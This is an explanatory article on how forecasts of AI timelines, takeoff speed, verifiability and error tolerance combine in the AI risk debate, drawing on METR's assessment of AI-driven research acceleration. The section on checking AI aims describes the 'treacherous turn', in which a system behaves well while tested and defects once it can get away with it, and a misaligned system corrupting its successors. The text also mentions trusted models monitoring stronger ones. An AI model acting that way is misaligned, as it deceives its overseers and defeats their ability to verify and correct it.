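# How disagreements about timelines, takeoff speed, verifiability and error tolerance combine in the AI risk debate

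## What are the four disputed questions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of skilled work, including most of the programming inside the companies that build them. Some researchers expect far more capable successors to put humanity's survival at risk. Others who have studied the same evidence think this is very unlikely. Much of the disagreement is about four questions: when very capable AI will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, how well people can check its work, and how much error the world can survive.

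"Catastrophe" in this debate means something that people could never undo. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project that brought together forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the danger. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that holds the human population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This strict definition excludes a future in which AI systems permanently hold power over a living and fairly prosperous humanity, though many people who worry about AI would call that a catastrophe as well.

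Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. A misaligned system may still be very competent, which makes it dangerous. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer model of AI progress, defines "substantially" to mean that the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

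Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at the work, and that workforce builds better AI systems. If the loop packs years of progress into months or less, they call this an intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that the process has no fixed starting moment. Today's systems already help to build their successors by writing code and supplying training data. The dispute is about when people drop out of the loop and how the pace changes once they do.

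A crux is a disputed question whose answer would change a person's overall conclusion. The word comes from a discussion technique that Sabien's *Double Crux* explains using the example of school dress codes. Suppose someone favours dress codes because they believe the codes reduce distraction and class differences among pupils. Good evidence that they do neither might end that person's support, so two people who disagree about dress codes do better to investigate whether the codes help pupils concentrate than to argue over whether the codes are good.

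The forum post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) defines a claim as a person's crux if that person gives it at least a 5% chance of being true and at least a 5% chance of being false, and if the answer would move their estimate of existential catastrophe by at least 5%. The post also allows for cruxes that count only in combination, and the four questions often work that way. For example, an early arrival date may not worry someone who is confident that people can check whatever AI produces, but it would alarm the same person without that confidence.

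Published lists of cruxes overlap only partly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, name three: whether present methods can reach human-level AI, how fast AI spreads through the economy, and how fast it improves. They wanted to explain why forecasts of dates differ, so verifiability and error tolerance hardly appear in their list. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about catastrophe itself, and their participants disagreed about how long AI will take to go far beyond humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult for an advanced AI, and how adequately society would respond. The last two belong under error tolerance. How often dangerous goals arise is a question about alignment, and whether anyone would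 notice them in time depends on verifiability.

### When does very capable AI arrive?

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. A short timeline is measured in years, while a long one runs to several decades or has no date because the forecaster doubts that present methods will reach that level. The date affects the risk of catastrophe because it determines how long researchers have to learn to align and check such systems, and how long governments have to write rules for them.

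A forecast date means little unless the forecaster specifies the milestone. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI with broadly human-level ability. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task came 69 years before the median date for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for adoption alone. Even under a single definition, the wording of a survey question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

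Narrower milestones help, and the table below lists several. Its levels of AI ability follow the AI Futures Project and its later *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The entry on visible effects follows Sarma and colleagues, and the entry on the point of no return follows Mowshowitz.

| Milestone | What is true once AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI can do all the coding of a leading AI project and replace its programmers |
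| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have its AI researchers and no people than the world's best human research team and no AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI substantially surpasses the best humans at nearly all mental work |
| Visible effects in the world | AI measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states |
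| Point of no return | Human decisions can no longer, in practice, change how things turn out |

The events in the last two rows need not happen last, or in that order. Visible effects can come long after a capability, so a computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues observe. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. The point of no return could also pass before most people notice anything, if the decisive system runs only inside the company that built it.

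### How fast does it improve after that?

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, or how quickly the world changes as a result. People measure it in three different ways but use the same words for all of them, which causes a good deal of confusion.

The classic measure of takeoff speed is the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked survey respondents how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level machines existing, and within thirty years.

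Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure takeoff by economic output instead. He called takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes more than 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be far outside historical experience.

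In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra prefers to measure takeoff speed by technological progress. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar technology over the past twenty years. Takeoff speed is the number of years of progress at that pace that fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the mental work in those fields. A value near one means no takeoff. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses much the same unit and sets its threshold at a century of progress in under ten years, a value above ten. Surveys cited in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) asked AI researchers about nearly the same threshold: technological progress more than ten times faster within five years of machines that do every task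 better and more cheaply than human workers.

The same events can count as a fast takeoff by one measure and a slow one by another. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and produce a superintelligence within months, on existing computers. By Bostrom's measure, takeoff is over, though batteries, factories and world output may have changed little in the past year. On the classic fast-takeoff view, as Cotra describes it, centuries' worth of new technology then follows within months, weeks or days.

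Whether self-improvement speeds up or fades depends on how quickly the AI workforce grows compared with how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this balance, when AI does all the research, as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the growing workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the last, for as long as *r* stays there. Shortages of computing power or data, or the months that a long training run takes, could still delay progress. A compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that a new AI method could use at once, would instead make capability jump without any self-improvement.

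Takeoff speed affects the risk of catastrophe mainly through the correction window, the time between AI systems that reveal serious flaws and AI systems whose flaws nobody could undo. A fast takeoff shortens this window, and some defences cannot keep up however good the AI is. Chan and colleagues give an example from biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture every dose of vaccine and get it to a patient.

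### How well can people check its work?

Verifiability is how reliably and easily people can tell whether AI work is correct and honest. When it is low, people don't notice bad work until someone has already built on it. The term covers two largely unrelated tasks.

One kind of verification is checking a single product, such as a program, a proof or a report. A computer can check a formal proof line by line. Chan and colleagues explain that progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback, because a model can make many attempts and learn from which ones succeed. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier or more expensive. Fuzzy tasks, such as choosing a research direction, are the hardest to check because they have no quick, objective test of success.

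Much ordinary work has some parts that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. Language models drafted most of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, and human reviewers found wrong publication years, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. The reviewers could settle each case by going to the original source, but a reviewer can't look up whether the report gives each school of thought its proper weight.

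The other job is checking a system's aims, which people have to infer from its behavior. A system that behaves well only because it is being tested looks the same during the test as one that pursues what its developers intend. The wiki page *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes a dispute over how likely a "treacherous turn" is, in which a system cooperates while it is weak and stops once it can get away with it. A system could produce any number of correct proofs and working programs and still take such a turn.

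The hoped-for remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. But the AI helper also needs checking, and Chan and colleagues consider the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. They worry most about AI doing AI research. People who withdraw from that research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find faults in it, and a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build.

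### How much error can the world survive?

Error tolerance is how many mistakes, and how large, can occur in building and using advanced AI without causing an irreversible catastrophe. If tolerance is high, people can notice mistakes and repair the damage, as they do with most other software. If it is low, a single serious mistake could cause damage that can't be reversed.

Error tolerance concerns the chance, *q*, that nobody can undo a serious error once it has happened. This is separate from the chance, *p*, that such an error happens. The chance of catastrophe by this route is *p* × *q*, which is 1% whether *p* is 50% and *q* is 2% or the reverse, but the two cases call for different precautions. Someone who thinks errors are common and nearly always reparable will focus on detection and repair, while someone who thinks they are rare and often irreversible will want to prevent the first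 one.

Some people leave *q* out of their estimates. One commenter on *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!* remarked that some estimates cover only whether AI will do what people want, and omit whether doom follows. A misaligned system might not lead to doom, and an aligned one still could. Another commenter imagined a country without nuclear weapons that adapts a freely downloadable superintelligence as a deterrent, to attack everyone else if an enemy destroys the country. In this scenario, an enemy does destroy the country, and the deterrent attacks without any AI system malfunctioning.

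*List of disagreements in AI safety* collects several of the narrower disputes that affect *q*: whether people can correct mistakes as they come up, whether small failures will precede a fatal one, whether failure would be obvious, and how easily developers who caught a misaligned system could then build an aligned one. People also disagree about how strong a guarantee safety requires, with the standards on the list ranging from mathematical proof, the most demanding, to the everyday methods of machine learning, the least. The hardest case for any view that tolerates errors is the first critical try, the first use of an AI system that could cause irreversible catastrophe if misaligned. Engineers usually learn from a failed first attempt, but they might not be able to in this case.

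### An example of how the answers interact

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect superhuman AI researchers in 2028. Ana expects superintelligence a few months later, because she thinks each improvement in AI will speed up the next. Ben expects it decades later, because he thinks AI research will run short of computing power for experiments. Neither view is far-fetched, since simulations by the AI Futures Project include takeoffs that last months and others that stall until more computing power arrives.

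Ana and Ben would give the same answer if asked when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. But Ana needs ways of checking an AI system's aims that already work in 2028, and a serious flaw found that summer would leave almost no time to fix it. Ben can accept poor methods in 2028, since people will have years to watch the systems at work and fix what they find. The extra decades would reassure him much less if he came to think that a superhuman AI researcher could itself do irreversible harm.

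## How do the arrival date and the speed of takeoff depend on each other?

Ana and Ben agree about the date but disagree about the pace. That is consistent, but the date and the pace are connected because AI systems already help with the research that leads to the first milestone. Whatever would make progress fast once superhuman AI researchers exist would probably also make them arrive sooner.

Recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next, links the arrival date to the speed of takeoff. Each round gains little while people still do most of the work, but the gain grows as AI takes over more of it. Anyone who learns that AI has doubled the pace of AI research should therefore expect the next milestone sooner and consider fast progress after it more likely.

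### When does the loop gather speed?

How the arrival date and the speed of takeoff depend on each other depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed stock of computers can do, and cumulative research effort is all the research done in the field so far.

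Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. If *r* is 2, efficiency doubles with every half-doubling of cumulative effort, which is a 41% increase. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 1.41 times as much work as the last. But after each one, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next takes only 1.41 ÷ 2, or 0.71, times as long. In general, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

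| Value of *r* | Extra cumulative effort needed to double efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, in units of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 0.71 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 300% | 2 | 1,023 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. If the first takes six months, all ten take about 20 months when *r* is 2, five years when it is 1, and more than 500 years when it is 0.5. When *r* is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would take only 3.4 times as long as the first.

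The arithmetic treats the series as endless, though no real series is. It also assumes that AI does all of the research, while today people still choose the direction and do much of the work. It treats *r* as constant, though *r* should fall as algorithms approach the best that the hardware allows. It assumes that a thousand AI researchers never duplicate each other's work, run short of computing power for experiments, or wait for a training run to finish. Some other simplifications make progress look slower than it would be. Companies keep buying computers, so the AI workforce would grow even without better software, and better software can make AI researchers more able as well as more numerous.

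Nobody has measured *r* for research done entirely by AI, because no such research programme exists yet. Outsiders can look for an early sign of the loop by checking whether AI companies are improving their models faster than before, and whether AI is the reason.

### What did METR find at Anthropic?

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let METR examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute,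 headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast it has risen since. The data included models that Anthropic never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date these by when most employees got access to them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

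The score has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking its other evidence into account, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the earlier period, and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny also reports that alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate. Anthropic's numbers may understate its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the recent speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

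Part of the rise could also be a single jump that came when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models. Such a jump need not happen again the next year, whereas a steeper slope might continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that a jump and an otherwise unchanged slope could describe the released models, but argues that the unreleased ones rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well. On that reading, the loop is real but weaker than a doubling suggests.

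The loop also requires AI to be the cause of the acceleration, and AI progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) describes a similar acceleration in the length of tasks that AI can complete, with growth rising from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times. The paper predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, took up a large share of computing budgets. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a part in late 2025.

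That guess is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for takeoff.

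In its public account in August, Anthropic had been more cautious, saying that AI was speeding up its research but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

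The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it may soon do so.

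### How much faster must the researchers be working?

A company that improves its models twice as fast must have sped up its researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The calculation divides progress in models between two sources, more training compute and better software. Growth in compute has not sped up, so software has to supply all the acceleration. If each source used to provide half of the progress, software must now improve three times as fast for the total to double, since half of 1 plus half of 3 is 2. If software used to provide two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

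Software improvements in turn require researchers and experiments, and experiments use computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

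Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Several months into the acceleration, each new improvement takes more work than the last, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the same pace. Cotra's final estimate, which is very uncertain, is that AI now multiplies research labour by roughly 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

This tenfold gain is in speed, as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. That is worth far more than having ten times as many colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of gain "serial labor acceleration" and describes even a fourfold gain as very unlikely when Mythos was new.

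The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour counted for only a third, the square would become a cube and the required gain would be 8 to 27 times. If labour counted for two thirds, a gain of about 3 to 5 times would be enough. Other estimates of the gain from AI are lower than Cotra's, but also older. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey of AI users thought AI had roughly doubled the value of their work by March 2026, but METR gave reasons to suspect that such answers are too high.

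Cotra's steps, taken in reverse, imply that doubling labour speeds up software progress by the square root of 2, or 1.4 times, and overall progress by only 1.2 to 1.3 times. Some well-informed people expected a similar speed-up for 2026. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times. If METR's figure is right, either AI became far more useful to researchers between spring and autumn, or the earlier estimates were too low.

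### What do OpenAI's figures add?

OpenAI's own measurements show that AI has taken over research unevenly. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still decided what to work on, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

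OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) appeared in November. It covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The figures below count only tasks that agents finished without human help, and come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

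| Research task given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, since the mix of tasks changed during the year. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but said that its coding agent had helped to produce key insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

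Anthropic instead measures the share of research and development work in which Claude does most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The measure relies partly on ratings that Claude itself produced.

These figures show how much work remains for people, though none of them measures the pace of progress. If AI did 80% of a researcher's job instantly and left the other 20% as slow as before, the researcher would work only five times as fast. For a tenfold gain, AI would have to eliminate at least 90% of the time the job takes. Agents that fail at more than half of their longer tasks seem unlikely to do that alone, though researchers can correct many of the failures.

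### How did forecasts move?

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. He expected it sooner than any of his co-authors did. By 10 November Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. They describe METR's assessment as the biggest reason for the change in their forecasts.

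Lifland and colleagues interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, or about 80% of a doubling if growth compounds. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The group then made new forecasts by several methods. The simplest extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further speed-up from automation, and puts the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. In the runs of the group's model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date was February 2027.

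Most of the change in date therefore does not depend on the loop getting stronger, because the straight-line forecast already falls in 2027 at the faster pace. The February date deserves less weight because it comes from the few runs that matched an outcome the model had given a very low probability, and the authors do not yet know why the model went wrong. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) also records that two members of the group, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and sooner again in 2026.

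Larger panels give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The milestone was a commercial AI system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance of it by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

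The survey came before METR's assessment, and the survey's milestone is broader than automating AI research. Neither fact explains a gap of more than twenty years, because top-expert-dominating AI is about as demanding as the survey's milestone, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI may arrive before 2028. The disagreement is probably about takeoff. Someone who expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but the survey's milestone only in 2050 would have to believe that AI-driven research would take 23 years to get from one to the other. Few people who believe in a strong feedback loop would accept that.

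The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious on at least one measure. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. An early version of Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. This is weak evidence about 2050, but it suggests that the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress in 2026.

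### What could hold the loop back?

The most common objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power, which AI researchers cannot create by writing software. In Cotra's model, ten times as much labour makes software progress only 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). The same assumption makes the loop much harder to sustain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and compute is fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress then speeds up only if *r* is above 2. At an *r* of 1, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before.

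One reply is that more efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. If that requirement fell as fast as software improved, the threshold would fall back to 1. Sceptics can answer that some ideas can be tested only at full scale, where companies use each gain in efficiency to train a larger model, so the experiments need as much computing power as ever. The limited evidence from Anthropic favours the optimists. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles disappear.

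A second difficulty is that good ideas get harder to find. The value of *r* already accounts for this, so the objection amounts to a claim that *r* is low. METR's result does not refute that claim, because even with a low *r*, a large new supply of labour will speed up progress for a while, and the speedup will then fade as the easy ideas run out. To keep progress at twice its old pace, AI has to multiply labour by more each year, because the human workforce grows no faster than before. If Anthropic's pace is still double in late 2027, that will be better evidence for a high *r* than a single fast year.

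Tasks that AI does badly could also slow overall progress. OpenAI says that as agents take over the easy tasks in its own work, the least automatable ones take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. The usual reply is that there are fewer and fewer such tasks, as the doubled success rates in OpenAI's figures show. But almost none could remain if the loop is to run at full strength, because if even a tenth of the work is still done at human speed, the whole can go at most ten times faster.

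Building chip factories, power stations and laboratories takes years, which would slow the growth of computing power and, even more, the spread of new technology through the economy. The software loop does not depend on new construction, since it runs on computers that companies already own. Some people conclude from the construction delays that takeoff must take years too. The delays are a strong reason to expect a slow takeoff as Christiano measures it, by economic output, but a weaker reason to expect a long gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

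### Why does a slow takeoff usually come late?

Most of the obstacles that would slow progress after the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher already exist. Companies compete for experiment compute, ideas are getting harder to find, and people do the tasks that agents fail at. Someone who thinks these obstacles are severe should therefore expect slow progress both before and after that milestone.

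Suppose a superhuman AI researcher is six years away at the historical pace of progress. The arrival date then depends on how AI changes that pace in the meantime.

| Pace of progress from now on | Years until arrival | Pace on arrival, compared with the historical pace |
|---|---|---|
| Falls back to the historical pace | 6 | 1 |
| Stays at twice the historical pace | 3 | 2 |
| Starts at twice and doubles every year | 1.6 | 6.2 |

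All three forecasters agree on how much progress is needed to reach the milestone. The one who expects to reach it earliest also expects the fastest progress at that point, and for the same reason. This is why short timelines and fast takeoff so often go together, and why one piece of evidence, such as METR's, can change both forecasts at once.

The pattern has exceptions, because an obstacle may become serious only after the milestone. For example, a company's millions of AI researchers may run out of computers for experiments in a way that a few thousand people never did. Ben expects something like this, so he can combine an early date with a slow takeoff.

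The reverse combination, a late date with a fast takeoff, is possible if present methods stall. Companies might keep building data centres for their existing products for another fifteen years before someone finds a method that works. The first superhuman AI researcher built with that method would then start with an enormous compute overhang, so the long wait would have made the takeoff faster. A deliberate pause could have the same effect if it stopped companies from training more capable models but let them keep buying chips.

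## Is an early arrival with a slow takeoff safer than a late arrival with a fast one?

A late arrival with a fast takeoff gives people decades to prepare but almost no time to react, while an early arrival with a slow takeoff gives them less time to prepare but more time to react. In the table below, arrival means the first superhuman AI researcher, and takeoff means the progress from that point to superintelligence.

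| | Slow takeoff (years) | Fast takeoff (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival (within a few years) | Little preparation, long correction window | Little preparation, short correction window |
| Late arrival (after decades) | Long preparation, long correction window | Long preparation, short correction window |

A late arrival with a slow takeoff looks safest, since it gives people more time both before and during takeoff. Yet in 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chose an early arrival with a slow takeoff. In a passage reproduced in the forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that an early arrival seems to make coordination easier and to leave a smaller compute overhang, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. A slow takeoff then gives people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

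Supporters of this view can agree that late and slow would be better if anyone could choose it, but they think waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. Their argument works only if a slow takeoff is safer, an early arrival makes one more likely, and a month during takeoff is so much more useful than a month before it that the slower takeoff makes up for the lost preparation.

### Is a slow takeoff safer?

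The main argument for a slow takeoff is that people can learn from each system before the next one appears. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which set out Altman's view, argues that a gradual transition lets the public and policymakers see what is happening and write rules in response. There is also a technical reason. Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) says the most viable defences against an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models monitor behaviour, supply training signals and help with alignment research. This is more likely to work if each generation is only a little more capable than the last.

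A slow takeoff also has drawbacks. While it lasts, more companies and governments can acquire dangerous systems, and each has a reason to deploy too soon in case a rival deploys first. Someone who worries mainly about unsolved technical problems and racing might therefore prefer a late arrival with a fast takeoff, which gives researchers more years to work and keeps the race short.

That preference assumes that the race begins with takeoff, but companies are already racing. A late arrival could also bring in more competitors. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that as hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team. A slow takeoff also leaves time for a frightening accident to lead competitors to accept rules.

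The length of a takeoff also matters less than its speed near the end. OpenAI expects even a transition that starts slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", which is when mistakes are most likely to be irreversible. If a takeoff lasts five years but most of the progress comes in the last three months, people will have spent years studying systems that were not very dangerous. OpenAI proposes that developers coordinate and slow down at critical moments. An early, slow takeoff would therefore depend partly on companies choosing to slow down when it matters most and they have the most to lose from it.

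### Does an early arrival leave a smaller compute overhang?

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* also uses "overhang" for any room leading companies have to scale up training quickly. Altman worries that chips keep improving whether or not anyone knows how to build AGI. After a ten-year delay, the first AGI might run on a small cluster, so a large data centre could run a huge number of copies. If AGI instead arrives while hardware is scarce, further progress has to wait for more chips.

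The website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same idea in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* If the smartest AI always needed nearly all of the world's hardware, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of powerful AIs that think far faster than people. Yudkowsky and Soares call this case for racing "a pretty bad argument" and consider racing suicidal while alignment is so far from solved.

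Commenters on Altman's essay raised a less pessimistic objection: if AGI arrives very soon, companies will still be able to greatly increase the computing power they use. A company with a working AGI could then raise far more money, buy far more chips and jump ahead. An early arrival leaves a small overhang only if companies are already spending close to the most they can. Otherwise, faster progress now mostly brings the date forward and still leaves room for a fast jump.

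Forethought goes further and argues that a later arrival probably means a *slower* takeoff, partly because the same obstacles slow progress before and after arrival. AI could also speed up its own progress by improving software, chip designs or chip production, and the fastest of these feedback loops will probably be automated earliest. An early takeoff would therefore come mostly from software improvements, which can happen within days, while a later one would depend more on factories.

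Forethought and Altman can both be right because they make different comparisons. Forethought compares a world where AGI turns out to be easy with one where it turns out to be hard, while Altman compares hurrying with waiting in the world we have. Evidence that AGI is far off gives us reason to expect a slower takeoff, but deciding to delay AGI does not.

### Can hurrying make the jump larger?

The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* uses a simple model to suggest that hurrying can backfire too. In the model, capability is the amount a developer spends on training, multiplied by the computing each dollar buys and by the capability the software gets from each unit of computing. Takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed level. If a developer reaches that level by spending 100 times as much, the product of the other two factors is 100 times lower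 than it would otherwise have been at that point. Those improvements can still be made after takeoff begins, and AI researchers can make the software ones quickly.

Spending more also means more AI researchers at the start, because the computer that trained the AI can then run copies of it. Under the model's assumptions, spending 100 times as much on training allows ten times as many copies. Since the copies partly duplicate one another's work, ten times as many do only about 3.2 times as much research.

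In the post's main example, developers use up the room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff, and the maximum speed of takeoff roughly doubles. Without the effect of the extra copies, the maximum speed rises by only 10%, so nearly all of the result depends on how much research the extra copies can do, which nobody has measured. The author set some of the numbers arbitrarily and warns that the post may be wrong in important ways. A commenter objected that the room for extra spending doubles every couple of years as chip production grows, so the model, which treats it as fixed, understates the benefits of spending early.

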